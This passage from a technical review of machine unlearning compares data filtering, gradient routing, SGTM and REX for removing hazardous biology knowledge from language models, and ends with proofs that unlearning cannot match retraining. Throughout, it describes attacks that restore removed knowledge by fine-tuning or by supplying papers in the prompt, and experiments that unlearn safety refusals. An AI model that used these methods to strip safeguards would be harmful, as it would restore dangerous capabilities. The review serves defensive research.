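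UNDO also needs a lot of compute, partly because it damages every weight equally. Several commenters on the team's post proposed damaging only the weights that matter most for the unwanted ability, and one guessed that this could give near-perfect robustness for 1 per cent of the original training compute. The team agreed that the idea was promising, and expected it to work best for narrow targets stored in few weights, such as single facts, and worst for broad abilities such as deception. The models in *LACUNA* would suit a test of this idea, because the experimenters know which weights hold each person's details. If adding noise to those weights and then briefly distilling the model made the details as hard to relearn as they are for a filtered model, the middle claim would be false for facts of that kind.

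## Models trained without the material

The filtered models in the distillation experiments had at most 300 million parameters and were poor even at English. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. These models differed mainly in whether that text included the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover. If a network can't have ordinary abilities without also storing hazardous biology, the models trained without that biology should have been worse at everything else or learned it anyway.

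### Filtering out a subject

The filter started from a list of keywords. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in the benchmark's biology forget set, and further checks cut the list to 6,178 terms linked to biological risk. A simple text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, including about 8.4 per cent of the web pages that made up most of the training data.

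The strong filter discarded every document the search flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which included many more scientific papers, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise hazardous biology, and discarded only those the classifier rejected. Even the most computationally demanding version added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

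Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. On a set of labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Even with the classifier, the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much so that little hazardous text would get through.

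### What the filtered models knew

The answers to the WMDP biology questions can often be guessed, and always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a test that hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each answer. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on either test.

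| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

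The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage probably comes from leftover cues and ordinary biology knowledge, and some may come from documents the filter missed.

This matters for the held-out fact tests, where 25 per cent stood for complete ignorance, because a model that has read very little of the hazardous material can evidently score 34. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Circuit Breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model until its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. When the answer options were shown, it lowered scores slightly more than filtering did. If an unlearned model does worse than one never trained on the subject, unlearning has probably disrupted its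 answers rather than made it ignorant.

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The largest loss in the table is 1.7 points, in general knowledge under the strong filter. It is hard to see how removing virology text would cause the 7-point gain on LAMBADA under the weak filter, so the gain may reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

So a network can lack most of a body of specialist knowledge and still answer questions about law, physics and everyday life about as well as an otherwise similar network. For this kind of target, the strongest version of the limit claim is false. Superposition and distributed storage don't force a network to hold knowledge of a subject that its training text left out.

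However, the result doesn't show how precisely a developer can separate hazardous knowledge from the rest of a subject. The filters also removed ordinary medical research, such as a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients. To check whether the models had kept harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, where entanglement should be worst, because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A network that was good at ordinary virology but lacked the hazardous knowledge would be much stronger evidence against a limit.

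The models were also weak for their size. On the full set of hazardous biology questions, the unfiltered one scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 72.4 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable model might work out more of what the filter removed, but so far the trend with size goes the other way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering lowered performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, although their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

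### How much retraining they withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers themselves. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps, compared with at most 1,570 in Deeb and Roger's retraining. It used 305 million tokens and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models treated with Circuit Breaking.

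They don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, and anyone able to run it could afford to continue. They expect an attacker would have more trouble finding good hazardous text to train on.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models treated with Circuit Breaking quickly recovered their knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles couldn't have taught the answers, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The filtered models serve as a control, which Deeb and Roger had only for their invented birthdays.

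O'Brien and colleagues also tried Roger's suggestion of teaching a model false information. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added these false versions to the last stage of training. This gave no clear protection beyond filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

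Making a network slower to learn a subject can by itself add a lot of resistance to relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also used gradient ascent during training to suppress medical knowledge. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on such papers as a model trained with filtering alone. The filtered model had little medical knowledge to remove, so most of the extra resistance must come from making the network slower to learn medicine.

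### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even a model that holds none of the unwanted knowledge can use it when a user supplies it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain this with animals in *UnUnlearning*. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops, but its developer has perfectly removed the concept of a tiger. A user can now write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped" as well, and the model would then no longer understand zebras.

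They call this ununlearning, and argue that it affects even exact unlearning, because a model that never saw the concept can be taught it in the same way. They present no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest case. They had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a different paper about hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one.

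Circuit Breaking protected better than filtering when an attacker supplied the abstract, even though it leaves knowledge in the weights that filtering keeps out. Models treated with it often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes such text. Combining the two defences helped, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

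The danger depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper to give a model can also read it. The tiger example is more worrying because the user provides only a short definition and the model supplies the rest from what it retained.

### Knowledge inferred from what remains

A model can also infer a missing fact from its remaining training data, as Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots*. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per label. Each statement gave the approximate distance or direction from the labelled city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, but none identified the labelled city.

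One distance places the city somewhere on a circle. A second usually leaves two possible points, and a third identifies the right one. The model saw each statement separately during training and had no chance to write out any reasoning. When asked afterwards to name the city, it was right 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among the five possible answers. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which food was common in the city, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

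The inference seems to have happened during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in a prompt instead, the model essentially failed, although they did not let it reason step by step.

They describe the ability as unreliable, and in 2024 they thought models were unlikely to show it with the much more complex inferences that matter for safety. Their training set was also unusually convenient, with thousands of clean hints attached to one label, whereas hints about a hazardous procedure would be scattered through unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and both models are now several generations old, so the 2024 assessment may underestimate current models.

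This sets a bound on what training without the forget set can promise. With $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the full data, $F$ for the forget set and $Y$ for the answer, as before,

$$I\big(A(D\setminus F),Y\big)\le I\big(D\setminus F,Y\big).$$

A filtered model's weights can't contain more information about the answer than the remaining documents do. If the answer is a random birthday, those documents contain no information about it, so the weights don't either. But for City 50337, the remaining statements almost determine the answer, so a filtered model may still produce it.

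### Three things a developer might want to remove

Cooper and colleagues separate these cases into observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, and latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in the data. For example, if the training data include the facts that Susan lives in Philadelphia and that Carlos is going to her house on Thursday, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day, even if this is never stated.

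Keeping material out of a model's training data does not always keep it out of the model's outputs. Cooper and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. None were unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but some were personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appeared, and the model can draw something very like him. The developers could remove those photographs too, but they would then have to decide whether to remove pictures of people in Mickey Mouse costumes and of other cartoon mice. They could instead filter the outputs, but the filter would have to recognise Mickey Mouse, so the system as a whole would still hold the information.

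Cooper and colleagues argue that removing data can't target latent information, such as a general understanding of how to make a toxic molecule. They are right that removal gives no guarantee, but *Deep Ignorance* shows that removing enough text from the training data can keep a model from learning most of a subject, even though nobody specified in advance everything the model might have derived from that text.

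Many reports of failed unlearning don't separate these goals. If an unlearned model answers from a document in the prompt, or deduces a fact from what the developer chose to keep, a perfectly filtered model might do the same. Such failures aren't evidence about whether networks can delete what they store, and better editing wouldn't prevent them. An investigator can tell which kind of failure has occurred by running the same test on a filtered model. The filtered models also gave the open-book answers, but they didn't show the recovery after fine-tuning on Wikipedia, so only that recovery was a failure of removal.

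### Skills that have no documents of their own

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. They don't expect it to work for tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which need no particular facts. To test this, they tried to make two 1.7-billion-parameter models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues comply with harmful requests. One of the models had been trained on text without toxic and harmful material. This filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They warn that larger models may behave differently.

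Skills lie between facts and tendencies. Some have recognisable examples in the training data. In the distillation experiments, researchers could filter out the relevant equations and word problems, so a small model learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. Finding an exploitable flaw in a program, however, requires reading code, understanding how a computer manages memory, and testing guesses, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming text. Leaving out every document about hacking would remove the names of known attacks and many useful examples, but a good programmer could still rediscover some of the methods.

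For a skill like this, the strongest claim of a limit may be true, because the wanted abilities together make up the unwanted one. Developers also lack a reliable way to decide what to leave out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences available for models with public weights, but notes that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company that keeps its weights private could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. This would restrict who can use a skill without requiring anyone to separate it from the abilities it is made of.

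## Training a model to keep one subject in separate parameters

A developer who wants to give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one normally has to train two models. The developer could instead train one model on everything, confine what it learns about the hazardous subject to a small set of parameters, and delete those parameters from the public copy. If this works, how much a network mixes one subject with others depends partly on how it was trained, and training it differently could make later deletion easier.

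### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets the developer choose which weights each example can change. It multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, by trying to remove its ability to tell stories involving trees or forests. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the updates from tree stories mainly to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. When all the tree stories were labelled, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. After a correction for general damage,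 gradient routing was only about as resistant to retraining as RMU.

The separation was incomplete in a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues directed the updates for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. After they also retrained the model on two hazardous examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology text and 0.03 on web text.

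### How Selective Gradient Masking works

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained their main model, which has 254 million parameters in 16 layers, on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

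An automatic classifier labelled the articles by topic, and training then followed a different rule for each of three groups:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology (3.7 per cent of the text) | All | Only the reserved ones |
| A random tenth of the other articles | All except the reserved ones, which are set to zero | All except the reserved ones |
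| The remaining articles | All | All |

An article on photosynthesis can therefore use what the whole model knows about grammar and chemistry, but it can change only the reserved weights. The training program computes every gradient as usual and then sets the gradients for the other weights to zero. If $\theta_b$ are the reserved weights, $\theta_s$ the shared ones, $g_b$ the gradient for the reserved weights and $\eta$ the step size, a simple version of the update is

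$$\theta_b\leftarrow\theta_b-\eta\,g_b,\qquad \theta_s\leftarrow\theta_s.$$

The rule for the second group trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them does less harm. The third group, unlabelled text, gets ordinary training because a developer can't be sure it is free of the unwanted subject. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

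### What deletion removed

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each loss into a compute penalty to make it easier to interpret. A penalty of 95 per cent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5 per cent of the training compute.

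| Compute penalty (%) | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with more of them on general text. SGTM removed the most biology and little general knowledge, but it damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter, which removed nearly all the biology by this measure. Shilov and colleagues still consider SGTM's trade-off better because, at any given loss on the retained subjects, it had a higher loss on biology than filtering did.

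The deleted knowledge was also slow to return. In a relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The RMU model took 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the roughly 137 million in the original training data.

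SGTM might have relearned slowly only because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge roughly matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, and they infer that some of the knowledge may have been only superficially erased.

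But the model had never learned biology well. Its compute penalty on the subject was already 85 per cent before deletion. In another version, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles also change the embeddings and part of each MLP's shared weights. The penalty before deletion fell to 30 per cent, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99 to 88 per cent. The larger reserve may explain some of the improvement before deletion. The extra biology left afterwards is probably stored in the embeddings and shared weights, which deletion doesn't remove.

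This trade-off may be specific to SGTM. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module for each restricted subject to every MLP. Training on a subject's text always updated that subject's module, and updated the shared weights about half the time. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The model did about as well on a subject with its module switched on as a model trained with that subject included, and about as badly with the module off as a filtered model. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

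Roland and colleagues also found that the removed subjects were about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as they were in filtered models. But their attack, which they describe as a model of a limited adversary, used about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' test.

### Tolerance of mislabelled text

A filter does not protect against documents it misses, because the model trains on them normally. SGTM can still direct much of what the model learns from such documents into the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set and some of the Spanish stories deliberately left unlabelled.

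When 20 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 per cent of that number. Shilov and colleagues call this percentage leakage. A model trained on data from a filter that missed the same stories would have 100 per cent leakage by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

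Cloud and colleagues call the underlying effect absorption. The shared weights learn little from unlabelled examples because the reserved weights already produce most of the required output. Suppose a model's score should be 1, and the score is the sum of the reserved and shared weights' contributions. If training on labelled examples has already raised the reserved weights' contribution to 0.9, and the shared weights contribute nothing yet, an unlabelled example leaves an error of 0.1. With a squared-error loss, the shared weights then receive a tenth of the gradient they would have received if the reserved weights had also contributed nothing.

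Two other results fit this account. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry in the activations, that entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They also tried keeping unlabelled tree stories out of the part of the network reserved for trees, so that part couldn't reduce the error on those stories. Deleting it removed the model's ability to handle tree stories, but only when every tree story was labelled.

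Spanish is an easy case because nearly every word identifies the language. A paragraph about bacteria in an article on hospital design is harder to recognise, and much of the information in it may be useful for other subjects. SGTM's intermediate result on medicine and chemistry suggests that absorption also works to some extent in such cases. The SGTM model retained more of those subjects than the strictly filtered model, but learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model.

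### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to produce models in which biology was entangled with other subjects to varying degrees. They then tried to unlearn biology with ordinary methods instead of deleting the reserved weights.

The experiment used six 254-million-parameter models trained on the same Wikipedia text. One had only ordinary training. The other five used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the training steps, or for all of them. The unlearning methods were also the same for every model, so differences in the results must come from the models.

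To measure entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues ran test articles through each model and averaged the final layer's activations over each article. Each article became a point, and each subject a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into another space and measures the distance between the clouds' averages there.
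- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections.

In all three, biology separated from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models fall roughly into two groups of three.

Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from every model with RMU, weight-distance regularisation and a form of gradient ascent that pushes hardest on tokens the model predicts confidently. The gradient-ascent method also had a retain term. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third.

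At that point, the least entangled models had lost about a quarter as much performance on the retained subjects as the ordinarily trained model under gradient ascent and RMU, and about three-quarters as much under weight-distance regularisation.

### Whether entanglement caused the difference

The result is clearest for gradient ascent, where the ordinary model suffered the most damage at every level of forgetting and the two groups of models were clearly separated. Under weight-distance regularisation, the models' error bars overlap, so the 1.3-fold difference may be noise. Under RMU, the model with 20 per cent SGTM steps did about as well as the least entangled group, although it measured as one of the more entangled models.

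The error bars also don't include variation between trained models. Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds, but they trained only one model for each share of SGTM steps, and two models trained in the same way might differ in how well they withstand unlearning.

A more serious problem is that SGTM changes more than entanglement. It concentrates biology knowledge in a known set of weights, which may make it easier for an unlearning method to target. It also trains the rest of the model to work without those weights, so damage to them should matter less. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change only entanglement.

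SGTM probably also left the models knowing less biology. Shilov and colleagues found a penalty of 85 per cent before deletion with the same number of reserved heads and neurons. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses from its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean that as much knowledge was removed from a model that knows biology well as from one that knows it poorly. Weakly learned knowledge may also be easier to unlearn. Comparing against an ordinarily trained model that had seen less biology, and so started with the same biology loss as the SGTM model, would help separate this effect from entanglement.

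The benefit was also less consistent for medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology. Under gradient ascent, the ordinary model again lost about 4 times as much as the least entangled ones. Weight-distance regularisation produced the same ordering, but the error bars overlapped. RMU produced no clear ordering.

The study measured collateral damage but not whether fine-tuning could restore the biology knowledge. In a less entangled model, RMU might hide that knowledge with fewer side effects while still leaving it in the weights. The benefit was smallest with weight-distance regularisation, the only one of the three methods designed to resist retraining. Perhaps disentanglement helps less when a method changes the network more deeply, but we can't establish that from one method with overlapping error bars.

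### How the wording of the training text matters

Developers may be able to influence later unlearning without masking gradients. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned three open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. They taught the models the same facts in different wordings, then tried to make the models unlearn some of the facts. One of the two datasets contained 862 facts about 100 people and their families, and the other came from TOFU.

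For each model, they plotted how much retained knowledge was left as unlearning became stronger, and took the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate, and higher scores are better. These are the scores for gradient ascent on the family facts, using one new wording of each fact to unlearn it:

| How the training text presented the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
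|---|---|---|
| Each fact separately, in one wording | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings for the facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings for the facts to keep, one for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Many facts combined in a paragraph about each person | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same paragraphs, with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 |

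Repeating the unwanted facts in several wordings made them harder to unlearn, which supports the concern that biology was easier to remove from SGTM's models because they had learned it less well. But rewording every fact, not just the unwanted ones, made selective unlearning easier, or at least no harder. Llama also learned the facts better this way, giving the right completion to an unseen wording a probability of 0.68, compared with 0.47 after training on single wordings. Better-learned knowledge therefore isn't always harder to unlearn selectively.

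The paragraphs had the largest effect. A paragraph might give a man's birth year, job, wife and children together, when only his job has to be unlearned. In most of these cases, unlearning removed the wanted facts about as fast as the unwanted one. Putting each fact in a separate sentence restored much of the difference in speed in these two models, but the gain was smaller in the third, Qwen3-4B.

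Wu and colleagues suggest that mixed paragraphs tie the facts together in the model, perhaps through its representation of the person's name, but they didn't examine the models' activations to check. They unlearned each family fact using a short sentence about that fact alone, so a simpler explanation for some of the effect could be that this text looked more like the separate training sentences than the dense paragraphs.

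Their experiments also covered only facts taught by fine-tuning and measured the probability of correct answers without a relearning test. The results are good evidence that the form of the training text changes the trade-off between forgetting and retention, but they don't show that it makes true removal easier.

### Support for part of each explanation

SGTM's reserved weights are evidence that neural networks don't have to mix all subjects together. The method uses an ordinary architecture and changes only which weights each training example can use and update. After training, deleting a small part of the network removes most of its biology knowledge and leaves its general knowledge nearly intact. The overlap that makes deletion difficult in an ordinary model therefore comes partly from how developers train the model, and a better training method can reduce it.

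The same experiments support a more modest version of the limit explanation. Ordinary training doesn't keep subjects apart, and every method Wybitul and colleagues tried damaged their ordinary model more than their least entangled ones. SGTM also did harm where subjects overlap in content, with a 38 per cent penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science. In their original proposal, Cloud and colleagues say that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could offer a better trade-off.

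If the limit were real, damage would rise with entanglement under every possible method. The controlled experiment can't show whether it does. It didn't include CIR, which leaves common directions alone and should therefore be less sensitive to entanglement. If CIR did equally little damage in all six models, the link between entanglement and damage would look like a weakness of older methods.

### Separating knowledge in a model already trained

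SGTM must be applied during training, so it can't directly help with a finished model. The developer also has to know in advance what someone will want removed, which is feasible for a subject like virology but not for the personal details of someone who asks for their deletion years later. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with arranging training text, where nobody can predict which biographical facts a celebrity will want forgotten.

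Wybitul and colleagues' results suggest that training can separate subjects that a network has already begun to mix. Their model that switched to SGTM after 40 per cent of its training ended up in the less entangled group, but the one that switched after 60 per cent did not. Converting a finished model this way might therefore take a large share of the original compute. The learning rate had fallen by the later steps, though, so further training at a higher rate might work faster.

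Developers can more easily confine what a model learns after its original training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes freezing the original weights and routing new learning into small added modules, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Deleting a module can remove an unwanted behaviour learned during this later training, but anything stored in the frozen weights remains.

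In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) also try to move knowledge the model has already learned. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, adds copies of them, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies and the router. General text passes through only the original experts, so the hazardous knowledge in them isn't reinforced and should fade. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

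On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on general knowledge by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models treated with REX and RMU on 250 million tokens of ordinary training data. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent with RMU, close to the original model's 83.2, and from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent with REX.

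This is the most direct evidence here that a developer can separate a subject after training, but the comparison favours REX. The developer reattaches the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public copy doesn't have those experts and would fine-tune the remaining weights directly. REX also freezes the attention heads and embeddings while it moves the knowledge, so any hazardous information there is left to the final round of RMU, which often suppresses knowledge without removing it. Showing that REX had removed the knowledge would require training the public copy on hazardous text and finding that it relearns about as slowly as a filtered model.

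## Proofs about unlearning from the forget set alone

REX needs ordinary training text as well as hazardous text, and SGTM must be applied during training. Someone who receives a deletion request may have only the finished model and the material to delete. Local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, is designed for that situation. Two proofs show that such methods can't, in general, achieve retrain equivalence.

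### The same data in two orders

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from how developers train language models in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. The same stages in a different order produce different weights, and a local unlearning method doesn't have access to that order.

Their theorem is about linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training has two stages, A and B. Each stage fits its own data but pays a penalty for moving away from the weights it started with:

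$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{prev}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the right answers, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

An invented example with a single weight shows why the order matters. Stages A and B each have one example with input 1, and the answer is 4 in A and 0 in B. If $\mu$ is 1, each stage moves the weight halfway to that stage's answer. Starting from 0, training on A and then B takes the weight to 2 and then back to 1. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 2. The two models were trained on the same data but have different weights. If the developer wants to forget A, the retrained model is the one trained only on B, and its weight is 0.

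### Why gradient ascent drives the models apart

Let the forget set have $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$ and answers $y_U$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}\big(X_U\theta_t-y_U\big).$$

Both models follow this rule, so subtracting one update from the other cancels $y_U$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, then

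$$\Delta_{t+1}=(I+M)\,\Delta_t,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U,$$

and after $t$ steps the original difference has grown to $(I+M)^t\Delta_0$. Multiplying by $I+M$ enlarges the difference along the directions that the forget examples use, and leaves it unchanged along all others. It never makes it smaller.

In the one-weight case, a step size of 0.05 makes $M$ equal to 0.1, so the gap between the models grows by a factor of 1.1 per step:

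| Steps of gradient ascent | Weight after A then B | Weight after B then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 7 | −1.85 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| 50 | −348 | −231 | 117 |

The theorem states the same thing for many weights, and for predictions. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs, and let $P$ keep only the part of a vector that lies along the directions the forget examples use. Then, after some number of steps,

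$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)},\theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

The number $\rho$ averages how strongly $M$ stretches the original difference, and $\sigma$ measures how much the test inputs reveal about those directions. Yu and colleagues prove that $\rho$, $\sigma$ and $P\Delta_0$ are almost never zero when the data come from continuous distributions, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially fast.

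The two models can't then both match one retrained model. If their predictions differ by more than 2, they can't both be within 1 of the retrained model's prediction. Similarly, if the average squared difference $d$ between their predictions exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of the models is further than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained one by the same measure.

### How much the theorem rules out

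The early rows of the example are more interesting than the exponential growth that follows. The first model reaches the retrained weight after about 3 steps and the second after about 7, so a developer could work out when to stop from the order, but would otherwise have to guess. After 50 steps, both models are hundreds of units away from the right weight of 0, a collapse that researchers already knew gradient ascent causes.

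When a model has many weights, gradient ascent may not produce the retrained model even if it stops at the best possible time. It never changes the weights along directions that the forget examples don't use, so any difference from the retrained model in those directions remains.

The theorem also covers only gradient ascent. NPO reduces its gradient as unlearning proceeds, so the factor of $I+M$ doesn't apply to it. Nor does the proof rule out a local rule that infers the training order from the weights.

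Another difficulty is that the corollary assumes both unlearned models have the same retrained model as their target. If the forget set is a small part of stage A, retraining in the order A, B gives one model and in the order B, A gives another. Each unlearned model could reasonably have its own target, so two models that end up different might both be right. The experiments on language models avoid this problem.

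### Four orders of the same fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems, and 4,500 refusals of unsafe questions. They trained four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last and the other three datasets always in the same order. Retraining without the refusals therefore follows the same recipe for all four versions.

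They then tried to make every model unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. (Unlearning refusals makes a model less safe, and they chose it only as a realistic stage of training.) The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of the standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the scores after one pass through the forget set were:

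| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

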